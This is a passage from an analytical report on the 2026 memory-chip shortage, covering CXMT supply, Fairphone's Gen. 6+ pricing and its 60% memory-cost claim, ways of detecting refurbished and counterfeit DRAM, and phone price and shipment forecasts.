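Another option is to buy from a manufacturer outside the three that dominate the market. The most important is the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which helped make older memory less profitable for its rivals in 2025. Barr reported in August, citing Nikkei Asia, that HP, Asus and Acer had started using small amounts of CXMT's DRAM in new laptops sold only in Asia. The American company Corsair has also used CXMT chips in memory for desktop PCs.

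CXMT has money to expand after its $486 billion stock market debut in Shanghai in late July. Unlike the three big manufacturers, it has shown interest in selling more memory for consumer products. But it first serves the Chinese brands it already works with. If HP can get only small amounts, a company that needs chips for 2,000 phones can't expect priority.

Politics also complicates buying from CXMT, particularly for companies that sell in the United States. In June the US Department of War added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies, partly for alleged links to China's industry ministry. The listing alone doesn't bar private companies from buying CXMT's chips, but it makes them risky for anyone with government customers. Apple has reportedly lobbied the White House for permission to buy them. The Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer responded with an open letter, also signed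 by several Republicans, asking Apple to reject CXMT's chips on national security grounds.

Apple can afford lobbyists and has other suppliers if lobbying fails. Framework could spend months testing CXMT memory and then find that it couldn't use the memory in its home market. Purism, which sells a phone with American-made electronics to customers who worry about security, would have an even harder time explaining why it chose CXMT.

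Jolla sells its phone only in the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland, so American rules matter less to it. But CXMT makes DRAM and not flash, so Jolla would have to either use its board for separate chips or find another company to package CXMT's DRAM with flash. It would then have to test the result and write new start-up settings.

In May, Raspberry Pi approved CXMT's 4 GB and 8 GB memory chips for the Compute Module 5. Raspberry Pi's *PCN 61* (2026) adds the 8 GB chip to the approved memory for the Raspberry Pi 500, a computer built into a keyboard, with the change due in July. Customers can tell which company made the memory from the markings on the chip. Raspberry Pi found that CXMT's chips closely matched the originals in specification and performance, so a company can manage the technical obstacles if it can pay for the testing and place a large enough order.

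## August and September 2026: Fairphone's new phone and its 60% figure

Jolla cut the standard DRAM in its phone from 12 GB to 8 GB, but Fairphone launched its first phone with 12 GB, the Fairphone (Gen. 6+), on 18 August 2026 for €649. It kept selling the ordinary Gen. 6, which has 8 GB, for €599. Four weeks later Raymond van Eck gave Reuters an estimate of what memory costs in cheaper phones, but several headlines wrongly presented it as Fairphone's own costs.

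### More memory in the same case

The two phones differ mainly in memory and processor. According to *Choosing Europe's Phone* (2026), a buyer's guide, both have 256 GB of storage, a memory card slot, a 6.31-inch screen, a 4,415 mAh battery and a 50-megapixel main camera. The Gen. 6+ has Qualcomm's Snapdragon 7s Gen 4 processor, one generation newer than the chip in the Gen. 6. In Fairphone's own laboratory tests, apps loaded and switched up to 24% faster on the new phone.

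Fairphone put the new electronics in the existing chassis. The 12 parts that owners can replace fit both models, so the company can order the same batteries and screens for both and keep a single stock of spares. In his post about the launch, van Eck criticised companies that spend millions on thinner frames and slightly different camera bumps and then charge customers for them.

Extra memory is more useful in a Fairphone than in most phones because Fairphone promises software updates until 2033, and apps will probably need more memory by then. Owners can replace a worn battery with a screwdriver but can't add DRAM.

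The higher price may cover little more than the extra memory. After Dutch VAT of 21%, the €50 difference between the models is about €41. That has to cover 4 GB of DRAM, a newer processor and any retailer's share. Jolla charged its customers €50 for 4 GB of DRAM alone. If Fairphone pays close to that, it earns less on a Gen. 6+ than on a Gen. 6.

### What van Eck told Reuters

On 16 September Reuters reported that smaller phone and laptop makers were preparing for years of scarce memory. Van Eck told the agency that memory can account for almost 60% of the parts cost of phones priced around $400. WinFuture similarly wrote that the share can reach 60% in lower mid-range phones. The Tom's Hardware headline was "Fairphone says memory now 60% of materials cost", which leaves out "can", "almost" and the price of the phones. The article gives the $400 figure further down.

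Fairphone doesn't sell a phone at that price. The Gen. 6+ costs $649 in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Fairphone brings its $649 repairable Gen 6+ smartphone to the US*. European prices include VAT, which Fairphone (2013) put at 21% on average in a cost breakdown of its first phone. Without VAT, the €599 Gen. 6 costs about €495, or $570 at $1.15 to the euro.

Memory should be a smaller share of the parts cost in a more expensive phone. Suppose a $400 phone contains $144 of memory and $96 of other parts, so memory is 60% of the parts cost. In a phone with the same memory and $200 of other parts, the share falls to 42%. Going from 8 GB to 12 GB of DRAM might add $40, which would raise the share to 48%.

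Fairphone's own share could therefore be between 40% and 50%, but the company hasn't published it. Van Eck would still have a good idea of what memory costs in a cheaper phone, because the same chips go into both. He also has an interest in the comparison, since it makes a €599 phone look like better value.

### Testing the 60% figure

If memory makes up a share *s* of the parts cost, it costs *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much as all the other parts together. At a share of 60%, that is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 times as much. At 15%, it is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18 times.

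If memory has gone from 15% to 60% of the total cost of parts while the other parts cost the same as before, it must now cost 8.5 times as much (1.5 ÷ 0.176, the new and old ratios of memory cost to the cost of the other parts). The other parts have gone from 85% of the total to 40%, so the new total is about 2.1 times the old one (0.85 ÷ 0.4). If memory's starting share was higher than 15%, its cost has risen by less.

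| Memory's share before the shortage | Rise in memory cost needed to reach 60% | Rise in total parts cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 15% | 8.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 6 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 4.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 3.5 times | 1.75 times |

Published prices suggest that memory rose to about six times its earlier price. TrendForce estimates that 8 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage cost three times as much in early 2026 as a year before. Applying Counterpoint's increase of more than 80% for phone memory in the second quarter brings that to 5.4 times, and adding TrendForce's third-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM brings it to a little over six. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different products from different firms.

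Some individual prices rose faster for a while. The price of one major kind of DRAM rose 75% between December and January alone, according to Tech Brew's *The great RAM grab has begun* (2026). But few prices seem to have reached 8.5 times their old level. Some of the worst increases were in Singapore's repair trade, where Fok (2026), in *Global AI boom takes its toll on Singapore's chip sector*, reported that computer memory prices rose by up to 500%, to six times their old level.

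A starting share of 15% therefore looks too low for these phones. Even if "almost 60%" means 57%, memory would have to cost 7.5 times as much as before.

Based on memory prices alone, a starting share of 20% fits best. If memory had started at 30% of the parts cost and its price had risen sixfold, it would now make up 72%, well above van Eck's figure. But Counterpoint's estimates of the rise in total parts costs, 70% for low-end phones and 52% for mid-range ones, fit a starting share of 30% better. The 70% estimate is close to the last row of the table and well short of the doubling that a 20% starting share would require.

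The two sets of figures probably differ because some manufacturers fitted less memory and some were still using chips they had bought earlier, so their spending per phone rose more slowly than the price per gigabyte. A starting share of 20% to 30% seems plausible for a $400 phone. IDC's estimate for mid-range phones was a little lower, and Omdia's for phones under $400 was a little higher.

Van Eck's figure is still higher than some others for 2026. Counterpoint put memory at 40% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone in the second quarter, though many of those phones cost more than $400, and Carl Pei of Nothing said around half. Memory can easily be a larger share of the parts cost for a small company than for a large one making the same phone. If memory costs a large company as much as all the other parts together, it is 50% of the parts cost. For a small company that pays 40% more for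 that memory, it is 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58%. "Almost 60%" is believable for some $400 phones, particularly from small manufacturers, but it is probably too high for the average one.

### How Fairphone got its memory

Van Eck attributes Fairphone's access to memory to its mission as well as its years of fair dealing with suppliers. He thinks suppliers want to support the mission because they like to show that their components go into repairable phones made under decent working conditions.

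With 12 GB in each, all the phones Fairphone sold in 2025 would need about 1.7 million gigabytes of DRAM. If the world's factories can make roughly 40 billion gigabytes a year, that is less than 0.005% of the total. A supplier could fill Fairphone's whole order without disappointing a larger customer, or turn it away without noticing the lost sales, so goodwill might well make a difference.

But van Eck doesn't name a memory supplier or describe a case in which one put Fairphone ahead of another customer. Pine64, Purism and MNT also have missions that many of their customers care deeply about, but all three had serious trouble with memory. They are also smaller than Fairphone and sell to a narrower group of people. A good cause may help a company that already buys regular quantities, but it doesn't seem to be enough for one that doesn't.

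Fairphone's steady orders from businesses and public bodies may matter more, because they are easier to forecast than shop sales. According to Fairphone, Airbus gives its employees Fairphones, Deutsche Telekom uses them internally and sells them to its customers, and several Dutch ministries offer them as work phones.

Van Eck's post also mentions "steady commercial contracts" but gives no terms. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, said in The Standard's *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* that contract pricing put Apple in a better position, but even Apple might have to raise its prices. An ordinary quarterly contract signed in the summer of 2025 would have expired long before the Gen. 6+ went into production, so Fairphone would have needed an unusually long contract to avoid the increases altogether.

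Fairphone may also have bought memory early. Its 2025 results report spending on inventory, although that could mean finished phones or other parts (Fairphone, 2026). It ended the year with €5.61 million in cash. If the memory for one phone cost €50, that would have bought memory for about 112,000 phones and left nothing for wages, screens or batteries. An early purchase may have helped for a few months, but Fairphone couldn't have stockpiled enough to last through the shortage.

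Fairphone may also benefit from the size of its assembler. TCL Mobile assembled the Fairphone 4 and 5 in Huizhou, China, according to Choosing Europe, which found no official statement about who makes the Gen. 6. TCL is a large electronics group that also makes phones under its own name. If an assembler of that size buys Fairphone's memory along with its own, Fairphone's order becomes part of a much bigger one. But nobody has confirmed who buys Fairphone's memory, and Light still faced harsh terms despite a similar arrangement with Foxconn.

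Goodwill and steady orders may explain why suppliers sold memory to Fairphone, but it could afford the higher cost partly because its phones are relatively expensive. In July, *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) described a widening gap between premium brands and manufacturers that depend on cheaper devices. A €50 increase in the cost of memory per phone would be only about 10% of the price of a Gen. 6 before VAT.

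Some people think Fairphone's prices are too high for the hardware, and TechRadar's *'Dead on arrival'* describes a split among readers over whether repairability justifies the price of the Gen. 6+. A company that charges more than its rivals for similar components has more money left to absorb higher memory prices, unless it spends the difference elsewhere. Fairphone spends some of it on sustainability. In Invest-NL's *Fairphone proves it's possible*, van Eck said that making a phone more sustainable costs an extra $20, and that the company needs to grow to absorb such costs.

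Keeping the old chassis also saved money. If a new case, with its moulds, testing and replacement parts, had cost €3 million, it would have added €20 to the cost of each phone over a run of 150,000. That is about half of the €41 that Fairphone gets for the upgrade after VAT. But the company can make this saving only once, and it has to pay for memory in every phone.

### Has Fairphone raised its prices?

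WinFuture reported in September that Fairphone had not raised its prices, and the company's list prices support this. In late October the Gen. 6 cost €599 in Fairphone's European shop, the same as when it came out in June 2025, and the Gen. 6+ still cost €649.

The newest Fairphone costs €50 (about 8%) more than the previous one at launch. It also has more memory and a faster processor, so this isn't a price rise for the same product. Telecompaper's *Fairphone updates Gen 6 phone with more memory, new processor* described the price as slightly higher than the previous model's.

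List prices also differ from what people pay. NieuweMobiel.NL's *Fairphone Gen. 6+ officieel* reported that the Gen. 6 was available for around €520 in August, and recommended it over the new model for most people. At full price, the Gen. 6+ was about 25% more expensive. In late September Fairphone labelled both phones "offer" in its shop menu, so it was apparently still running promotions.

A company can charge more for a phone without changing the list price by ending its discounts. If the €520 phone went back to €599, buyers would pay 15% more. There is no sign that Fairphone did this. The discounts support van Eck's claim better than the list prices do, because a company that wanted to raise prices quietly would have ended the discounts first.

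Van Eck is less fair to his competitors, accusing the industry in his post of cutting specifications or quietly raising prices to protect profit margins. Some companies may have done that, but many makers of cheaper phones had hardly any margin left. A company that sells a $150 phone can't offset some of the higher memory costs by reusing a chassis and then absorb the rest.

### Sales growth

Fairphone's sales grew quickly while the wider phone market shrank. Its best-known figure is 83% growth in the last quarter of 2025, which Fairphone presented as evidence that expensive memory was making people choose phones that last.

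| Period | Growth over the same period a year earlier | What grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full year 2025 | 41% | Phones sold |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 83% | Not specified |
| First quarter of 2026 | 116% | Shipments |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 48% | Phones sold |
| First half of 2026 | 74% | Phones sold |

Fairphone called the 83% an "average" and didn't say what it measured. It also listed growth of 122% in France, 80% in the Netherlands, 43% in Germany and 10% in the UK, but the simple average of those four figures is 64%. Android Central's *I want a phone I can actually fix* gave the total as 83.7% and described it as growth in sales.

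The number is plausible if it refers to phones. Fairphone sold about 42,000 more phones in 2025 than in 2024. If a quarter of its 2024 sales came in the last three months of that year, 83% growth would account for about 21,000 of those additional phones. The other half would have come earlier in 2025.

The 116% figure comes from Android Central's *Smartphone sales are down, but Fairphone is having a breakout year* (2026), which contrasted it with a 6% fall in global shipments. In September, Telecompaper's *Fairphone starts series C round to raise EUR 50 mln after record H1 sales* reported the figures for the second quarter and the half-year. The quarterly and half-year figures are consistent if Fairphone made 38% of its first-half 2025 sales in the first quarter, which is plausible because the Gen. 6 came out in June.

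That launch also makes the growth harder to interpret. In early 2026 Fairphone was comparing sales of a fairly new phone with sales of the ageing Fairphone 5 a year earlier. People who had never owned a Fairphone made up 78% of the new phone's early buyers. Growth slowed from 116% to 48% in the quarter when the year-earlier sales began to include the Gen. 6. Fairphone had also spent more on marketing and added sales partners.

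The memory shortage probably helped. As competing phones became more expensive or lost features, a Fairphone at the same price became better value. But the company's figures can't separate this from the effects of a new model and more advertising. The second half of 2026 should be a better test, because the Gen. 6 was on sale throughout the same period in 2025.

Growth also varied widely between countries. In the UK, it rose from 10% in the last quarter of 2025 to 241% in the first quarter of 2026. Swings like that are hard to forecast, even for a company with steady business customers.

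### Who pays for the memory

Fairphone had very little profit to absorb higher costs. Its revenue grew by 35% in 2025, but the number of phones it sold grew faster, so revenue per phone, including income from headphones, accessories and spare parts, fell from about €527 to €505. Its net loss narrowed from €4.94 million in 2024 to €1.91 million in 2025, and its operations brought in €5.47 million in cash.

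If memory costs rose by €50 per phone and Fairphone sold as many phones as in 2025, it would pay an extra €7.3 million a year. That is more than the cash it held at the end of 2025 and nearly four times its net loss. With sales up by 74%, the extra cost would be higher. Savings on the chassis and cheaper stock from 2025 could cover part of it, but Fairphone has probably also accepted a thinner margin.

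At the start of September, two weeks after the launch, Fairphone began looking for at least €50 million from investors. It wanted the money for expansion and to cover higher costs, according to an article in the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, listed on Drimble as *Fairphone zoekt investering voor expansie en om hogere kosten te dekken* (2026). The headline doesn't mention memory, and a company whose sales are growing this fast needs more cash for parts anyway. But if some of those higher costs are for memory, new investors would help keep the phone at €599.

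## September 2026: testing for refurbished and counterfeit memory chips

According to WinFuture, Jolla tests samples from every delivery of memory chips to look for refurbished ones, which have been taken out of old equipment, cleaned up and sold as new. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026) that Jolla stress-tests every batch in full, running the chips under heavy load for a long time. Both accounts go back to the same Reuters report. WinFuture's version is more likely, because testing thousands of loose chips one by one would be slow and expensive for a company of Jolla's size. Neither article mentions Jolla finding any refurbished chips.

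Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that small manufacturers "have to test for fake chips". "Fake" is a broader term than "refurbished", since it could also describe a slow chip with a fast chip's markings or an empty package. A refurbished chip is harder to catch because it was made by the company named on it and usually works.

### Why old chips come back in a shortage

To recover a memory chip from a phone, a recycler has to heat the board until the solder melts, lift the chip off, clean it and attach new solder balls, a step called reballing. Recovering chips this way isn't worth the trouble when new ones are cheap.

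Suppose recovering used chips costs $6 per chip and half of them survive, so each good one costs $12. If a new chip sells for $8, recovering old ones isn't worthwhile. If a shortage raises the price of a new chip to $30, a recycler can sell a recovered one as used for $20 and make $8. A seller who passes it off as new might get $28 and make $16, twice the profit.

In December 2025, Geerling wrote that some companies might start scavenging memory chips from other systems if prices kept rising. Suppliers have cut production of LPDDR4X, but old phones are a good source of it. Phones such as Huawei's P30 Pro, released in 2019, contain LPDDR4X, and many phones of that age are now scrap.

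Buyers also become less careful. A company with no allocation may have to buy from a broker it has never dealt with, and if it spends two weeks checking the seller, another company may buy the chips first.

### Kinds of counterfeit memory

A used chip sold as new may have years of life left, but the buyer can't tell how many. In *How bad is the memory crunch?*, Moon (2026) quotes an engineer at a South Korean chip-testing company who says that a recovered LPDDR4X chip can perform as well as a new one, but "the problem is that you don't know what it's been through." The supplier may also know little about how the chip was used. The heat of reballing can cause microscopic cracks or damage the connections inside.

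The number of times a chip has been heated matters too. J-STD-020, an industry standard for testing how well chip packages withstand soldering, uses three passes through a soldering oven. A reballed chip is heated at least four times after it leaves the factory: when it is first mounted, when the recycler removes it, when it gets new solder balls and when the next manufacturer mounts it. Plastic packages also absorb water from the air over the years, and if nobody dries the chip before heating it, the water turns to steam and can split the package.

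To relabel a chip, a forger sands off the original text, covers the scratches with a thin black coating and prints the part number of a faster, larger or newer chip. A slow chip relabelled as a fast one may work on a test bench but later cause crashes in a warm pocket.

Factory rejects are new chips that failed the manufacturer's tests. The manufacturer should destroy them or sell them as a lower grade for undemanding products, but some end up on the market as full-grade parts. They can look perfect because they have never been on a circuit board. Typically a few of their memory cells are faulty, or they fail only when hot.

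Forgers have more ways to fake memory modules. They can put a well-known brand's label on a module with poor chips, or rewrite the data on the small identity chip, which the computer reads to find the module's size and speed. The crudest fakes have dummy chips under a metal cover. Some companies openly sell dummy modules with coloured lights to fill empty slots in gaming PCs, so dummy modules aren't always fraudulent.

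### What each check can find

Checking the paperwork is the cheapest test. A buyer can ask for an unbroken set of records tracing the chips from the manufacturer to the current seller, and compare the date and lot codes on the chips with those on the packaging. This works well when the seller is an authorised distributor. But it won't catch forged paperwork, and a broker may not know where a chip came from.

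Inspecting chips under a microscope requires little more than an employee's time. Sanding leaves fine parallel scratches, and solvent can wipe off a false coating. Used chips may have traces of flux (the chemical that helps solder flow), uneven solder balls, scratched contacts or remains of the glue that many phone makers put under their chips. Careful refurbishers can remove most of these signs of use, and factory rejects don't have them.

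An X-ray shows the silicon and wiring inside a chip's package without damaging it. The inspector compares the image with one of a chip known to be genuine. An empty package is obvious, and so is a chip with two layers of silicon where there should be four. But a used chip may look exactly like a new one in an X-ray, and hairline cracks are often too fine to see. Ultrasound is better at finding places where the layers have separated.

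The buyer can also check the identity data stored in the chip. The processor can read an LPDDR chip's manufacturer and capacity, which exposes many false labels. This takes little effort on a finished phone, but a loose chip needs a special test socket.

Flash storage records its own wear, but DRAM doesn't. In the combined package that Jolla uses, the flash's record can also show that the DRAM is used, because both have been in the same devices for the same time. If the flash reports that it has used up a third of its life, the DRAM isn't new either.

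However, the wear record usually counts in steps of 10%. If a 256 GB flash chip can be written in full 1,000 times, the first step covers 100 full writes, or 25,600 GB. A phone that writes 20 GB a day would still report the lowest level of wear after three and a half years. Someone with the right tools may also be able to reset the record.

Capacity and pattern tests write data to every part of the memory and read it back. To catch a chip with less capacity than its label states, the test has to fill the whole memory before it reads anything. If a 4 GB chip is labelled as 8 GB, the second half of the data overwrites the first, and a test that checks each value straight after writing it would miss this. Writing and reading 12 GB takes about two and a half seconds at 10 GB per second, so a factory can run several patterns on every finished phone. These tests find dead cells and crossed connections,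 but most used chips pass them.

Heat makes the tests harder to pass. The charge in a DRAM cell leaks roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so weak cells that hold their data at room temperature may lose it at 85 °C. Testing at high temperature is the best way to catch factory rejects and slow chips relabelled as fast ones. Switching between hot and cold is better for finding cracks, because the materials expand by different amounts and pull the cracks open.

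Long stress runs also age the chip, though less than one might expect. Engineers often estimate the speed-up with the Arrhenius equation:

speed-up = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1 ÷ *T*use − 1 ÷ *T*test)]

*E* is the energy needed to set off the fault, commonly assumed to be 0.7 electronvolts, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For a phone that normally runs at 40 °C and a test at 85 °C, the speed-up is about 26, so four days of testing are equivalent to about three and a half months of continuous use. The test will expose a chip that is about to fail, but not one that will fail in two years.

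Opening the package is the last resort, because it destroys the chip. A laboratory dissolves the plastic with acid and reads the markings on the silicon, which identify the manufacturer and the design. Relabelled chips rarely pass this check, but it is of little use for Jolla's problem, because the silicon in a refurbished SK Hynix chip is genuine.

Stress tests have a similar weakness, because they can show that a chip works but not that it is new. Jolla will probably learn more about whether its chips are new from the supplier's records, a microscope and the flash wear record than from days of testing in an oven. The stress tests are still useful for checking whether the chips are good enough to put in a phone.

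SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, publishes three standards on counterfeit parts: AS5553 for companies that buy parts, AS6081 for independent distributors, and AS6171 for test methods, including X-ray and opening the chip's package. The Independent Distributors of Electronics Association publishes IDEA-STD-1010, a guide to visual inspection. The SAE standards were written for aircraft and weapons, where one bad chip can be very expensive. A small phone maker can use the methods without paying for the whole programme, or ask a broker whether it follows AS6081.

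### How many chips to test

A company that tests samples has to decide how many. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a batch is bad and the company tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips in a batch are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one bad chip. If only 1% are bad, the chance falls to about 45%.

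| Chips tested | 20% of batch bad | 5% bad | 1% bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | Over 99% | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, a company needs to test about 3 ÷ *p* chips, where *p* is the share that are bad. That is 60 chips if 5% are bad and 300 if 1% are. The number hardly depends on the size of the batch, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample, so small companies have to test a larger share of their chips. Sixty chips are 3% of the memory for a batch of 2,000 Jolla phones, but would be a negligible part of an order for a million.

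The formula assumes that the test detects every bad chip, which isn't realistic for used chips. If it detects only half of them, a batch with 5% bad chips behaves like one with 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 drops from 95% to 78%.

It also assumes that the samples are random. Chips arrive on reels or trays, and a dishonest seller may mix one reel of used chips with nine reels of new ones. Sixty samples from the first reel would probably include no used chips, while six from each reel would certainly include some.

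If all 60 samples pass a test that catches every bad chip, the company can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the batch is bad. In a batch of 2,000, that could still mean up to 100 bad chips.

The cost depends on how many of them fail. If repairing a phone costs €200 and all 100 fail within the guarantee period, the bill is €20,000, or €10 for every phone in the batch. If only a fifth fail, the bill is €4,000. It would be hard to justify an expensive laboratory analysis of every delivery on those figures, but a day of checking chips under a microscope would easily save more than it cost.

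The shortage also makes it harder to act on the test results. In a normal year, a company that found one used chip in 60 could return the whole batch and order another. In 2026 a replacement may not be available, and the seller can find a less demanding buyer. The company might do better to keep the batch, inspect every chip and ask for a discount, though the seller may refuse.

### What has turned up so far

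One case from August 2026 involved a module that was supposed to be a 32 GB Kingston FURY Beast, a popular kind of DDR5 for desktop PCs. Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian site, relays the buyer's post on X. The module looked undamaged from the outside, but when the buyer took off the metal heat spreader, they found DDR4 chips soldered to a DDR5 circuit board.

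The chips bore a Micron part code, D8DDZ, but their physical features didn't match it. The board had flux left on it, some contacts were unused, and the contact pattern differed from that on real Kingston modules. The module didn't work at all.

New DDR4 had become more expensive than DDR5, but the forger didn't need new chips. Because the module was never going to work, the forger could use old or dead DDR4, which costs almost nothing. The module only had to fool a buyer who looked at the label. Anyone who plugged it in would have known within a minute, so this kind of fraud is a danger mainly to people who can't return what they buy. A laptop maker that tests its parts would catch it.

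Nobody can tell from one buyer's post how common such fakes are. Organisations such as ERAI, an American company that collects reports of suspect parts, and GIDEP, a reporting programme run by the US government and industry, count the cases reported to them. But they depend on buyers noticing and reporting bad parts, and they don't know how many good chips were sold in the same period, so they can't work out what share of the memory on sale is counterfeit. They probably also miss used chips in cheap phones, since few owners will ever check.

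TrendForce estimates that about 3% to 4% of smartphones sold in 2026 will contain reballed (reused) memory and that the share could reach 7% to 9% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *High DRAM prices push smartphone makers towards reballed memory* (2026). Based on Counterpoint's forecast of 1.08 billion phones for 2026, that is 32 to 43 million phones this year, and it would be 76 to 97 million next year if the market stayed the same size.

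Evertiq describes phone brands choosing reballed memory for their cheapest models to absorb some of the cost without raising prices, so these figures are not estimates of counterfeiting. The chips are mostly 4 GB LPDDR4X, in 4G phones that sell for less than 1,299 yuan (about $190) in China. The brands have a strong reason to do this, because memory now makes up 54% of the component cost of a typical low-end phone, up from 20% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint figures quoted by Moon.

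The reused chips do little to relieve the shortage. At 4 GB each, 32 to 43 million phones contain 130 to 173 million gigabytes. That is less than 2% of the DRAM in the year's phones, assuming the average phone has about 8.4 GB, as it did in late 2025. TrendForce also doesn't expect reballed memory to slow the rise in contract prices much.

### Purism and the five-chip lots

Pritchard reported on 27 November that Purism had turned to eBay, where the risk of getting a bad chip is high, and had bought lots as small as five chips. The day before, The Wall Street Journal's *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (2026) had described companies across the industry scrambling for memory. Purism doesn't seem to have described the purchases itself, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

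The story is believable for a company of Purism's size. In mid-November, the crowdfunding page for its next phone, *Librem 5 v2*, showed 43 orders towards a goal of 2,500, with 93 days left. If each phone needs one memory chip, nine lots of five would cover those 43 orders, and 500 lots would cover the goal. The eBay chips were more likely for products Purism already sells, since it hasn't built the new phone yet.

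Purism can also afford to overpay. The new phone costs $1,599, so an extra $100 for a memory chip would be about 6% of the price.

Sampling doesn't work for such small lots. If one chip in a lot of five is bad and Purism tests a single chip, it has a 20% chance of picking the bad one. Opening a chip with acid would destroy a fifth of the purchase and reveal little about the other four. The lots may also come from different sellers, so a good result for one lot doesn't show that the next is good. But a company that buys five chips can inspect all five under a microscope and run each finished device for several days, which would be impractical for a company that buys 50,000.

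Some of Purism's security-conscious customers may not want parts from an unknown seller. The worry is more reasonable for flash than for DRAM, because most flash packages for phones include a small controller whose software someone could have tampered with. Tampering is unlikely in an ordinary lot of surplus chips, where worn or damaged parts are a much bigger risk.

### Honest reuse

Reusing old memory is sensible in a shortage if the buyer knows about it. Commodore described the recycled memory in its Callback flip phone as "post consumer", according to James. Calling it new would have been fraud. Customers who know the memory is recycled can choose to save money, or pay more for new chips if they want the phone to last ten years.

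Framework's customers take less risk when they reuse their old modules, because nobody has to heat the chips and the owner usually knows the module's history.

The Chinese budget phones are harder to judge. If a brand knowingly buys used chips and tests them properly, nobody has cheated it. But someone who pays for a new phone will assume its parts are new unless the brand says otherwise. Evertiq reports that the quality of reballed chips is less consistent, which could mean shorter lifespans and higher warranty costs. For a buyer with $190 to spend, a phone with a five-year-old memory chip may still be better than no phone, but it should come with a decent guarantee and a label saying the chip is used.

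Disclosure also works only if every seller passes it on. A recycler may tell a broker that its chips are reballed, but the broker may then mix them with new ones and sell the lot to a company like Jolla without saying so. This can happen more often as more reballed memory circulates. TrendForce expects the use of reballed chips to spread gradually to more expensive phones, and the first phones with LPDDR5, from 2020, are now old enough to be scrapped for their chips.

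## September to December 2026: what buyers pay and when makers expect relief

By early September 2026, phones already on sale cost 15% more on average than at the start of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Existing Smartphone Prices Climb About 15% in 2026* (2026). The figure comes from the firm's database of more than 4,000 models worldwide. Manufacturers had raised the prices of over 40% of models, which had never happened before, and some phones had nearly doubled in price. New phones cost 25% more than their equivalents a year earlier.

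If the average counts every model equally and includes those whose prices stayed the same, the others rose by as much as 37% on average.

The 15% figure compares each model with itself, so unlike an average selling price, it leaves out the effect of cheap phones disappearing. If a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $500, its average price is $300. When the cheaper phone goes out of production, the average rises to $500, although neither price has changed. This is probably one reason forecasts of the average selling price show larger increases for 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphones Data and Research* puts the rise at 22%, to $450, and IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* puts it at 27.6%, to $581. These averages are so far apart that the two firms are probably measuring different prices, such as wholesale and retail.

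### Why prices rose most in India

| Market | Average price rise for existing phones in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| India | 21% |
| Asia Pacific | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 18% |
| Latin America | 16% |
| China | 10% |
| Europe | 7% |
| United States | 5% |

Much of the difference comes from which phones people buy. Cheap and mid-range phones, whose prices depend most on the cost of memory, make up a large share of sales in India, the rest of Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Buyers in Latin America also lost some of their usual discounts, so they paid more even when list prices stayed the same.

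In China, Europe and the United States, manufacturers mostly kept the prices of existing phones the same and charged more for new ones. Android Authority (2026) reported that Samsung, Google and Motorola had raised the American prices of their latest flagships, mostly by around $100. The 5% figure therefore understates the increase for someone buying a new flagship. Many Americans pay in monthly instalments, which makes an increase less noticeable because $100 spread over 36 months is less than $3 a month.

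Fairphone kept the Gen. 6 at €599, which was better than the European average. Its new Gen. 6+ cost 8% more than the previous model, an increase a third as large as the worldwide one for new phones.

Some customers responded to the higher prices by keeping their old phones longer, choosing less storage or buying refurbished phones. Counterpoint had forecast in June that the market for used and refurbished phones would grow by 13% in 2026.

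### Forecasts of phone sales

The forecast of a 13.9% fall in phone shipments that WinFuture quoted in September first appeared in Counterpoint Research's *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record*, published on 1 June 2026. Such a fall would bring the total down to 1.08 billion phones, the lowest since 2013. Counterpoint considered memory the main cause. It expected LPDDR prices in the second quarter to be triple their level at the end of 2025, and the supply of older LPDDR4 to shrink by more than 40% over the year. It also blamed the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

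Counterpoint has changed its forecast several times.

| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Down 2.1% | | |
| February 2026 | Down 12.4% | | |
| June 2026 | Down 13.9% | | Recovery |
| August 2026 | Down 14.3% | Down 1.4% | Up 4.8% |
| November 2026 | Down 13.9% | Down 6% | Up 6% |

Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments changed most between December, as reported in ICTbusiness' *Counterpoint Revised Down Its 2026 Smartphone Forecasts*, and February, in the firm's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026). Memory prices rose far faster than the firm expected between the two forecasts. The 13.9% decline WinFuture quoted was already slightly out of date, because Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Market to Fall 14% in 2026* (2026) had forecast a 14.3% decline. By November, Counterpoint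 was again forecasting a 13.9% decline.

The November update gave a much worse outlook for 2027. Counterpoint's principal analyst, Yang Wang, said the industry had expected 2026 to be the low point, but memory had stayed scarcer than anticipated, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026) adds that several large contract manufacturers had reduced capacity after big Android brands cut their orders.

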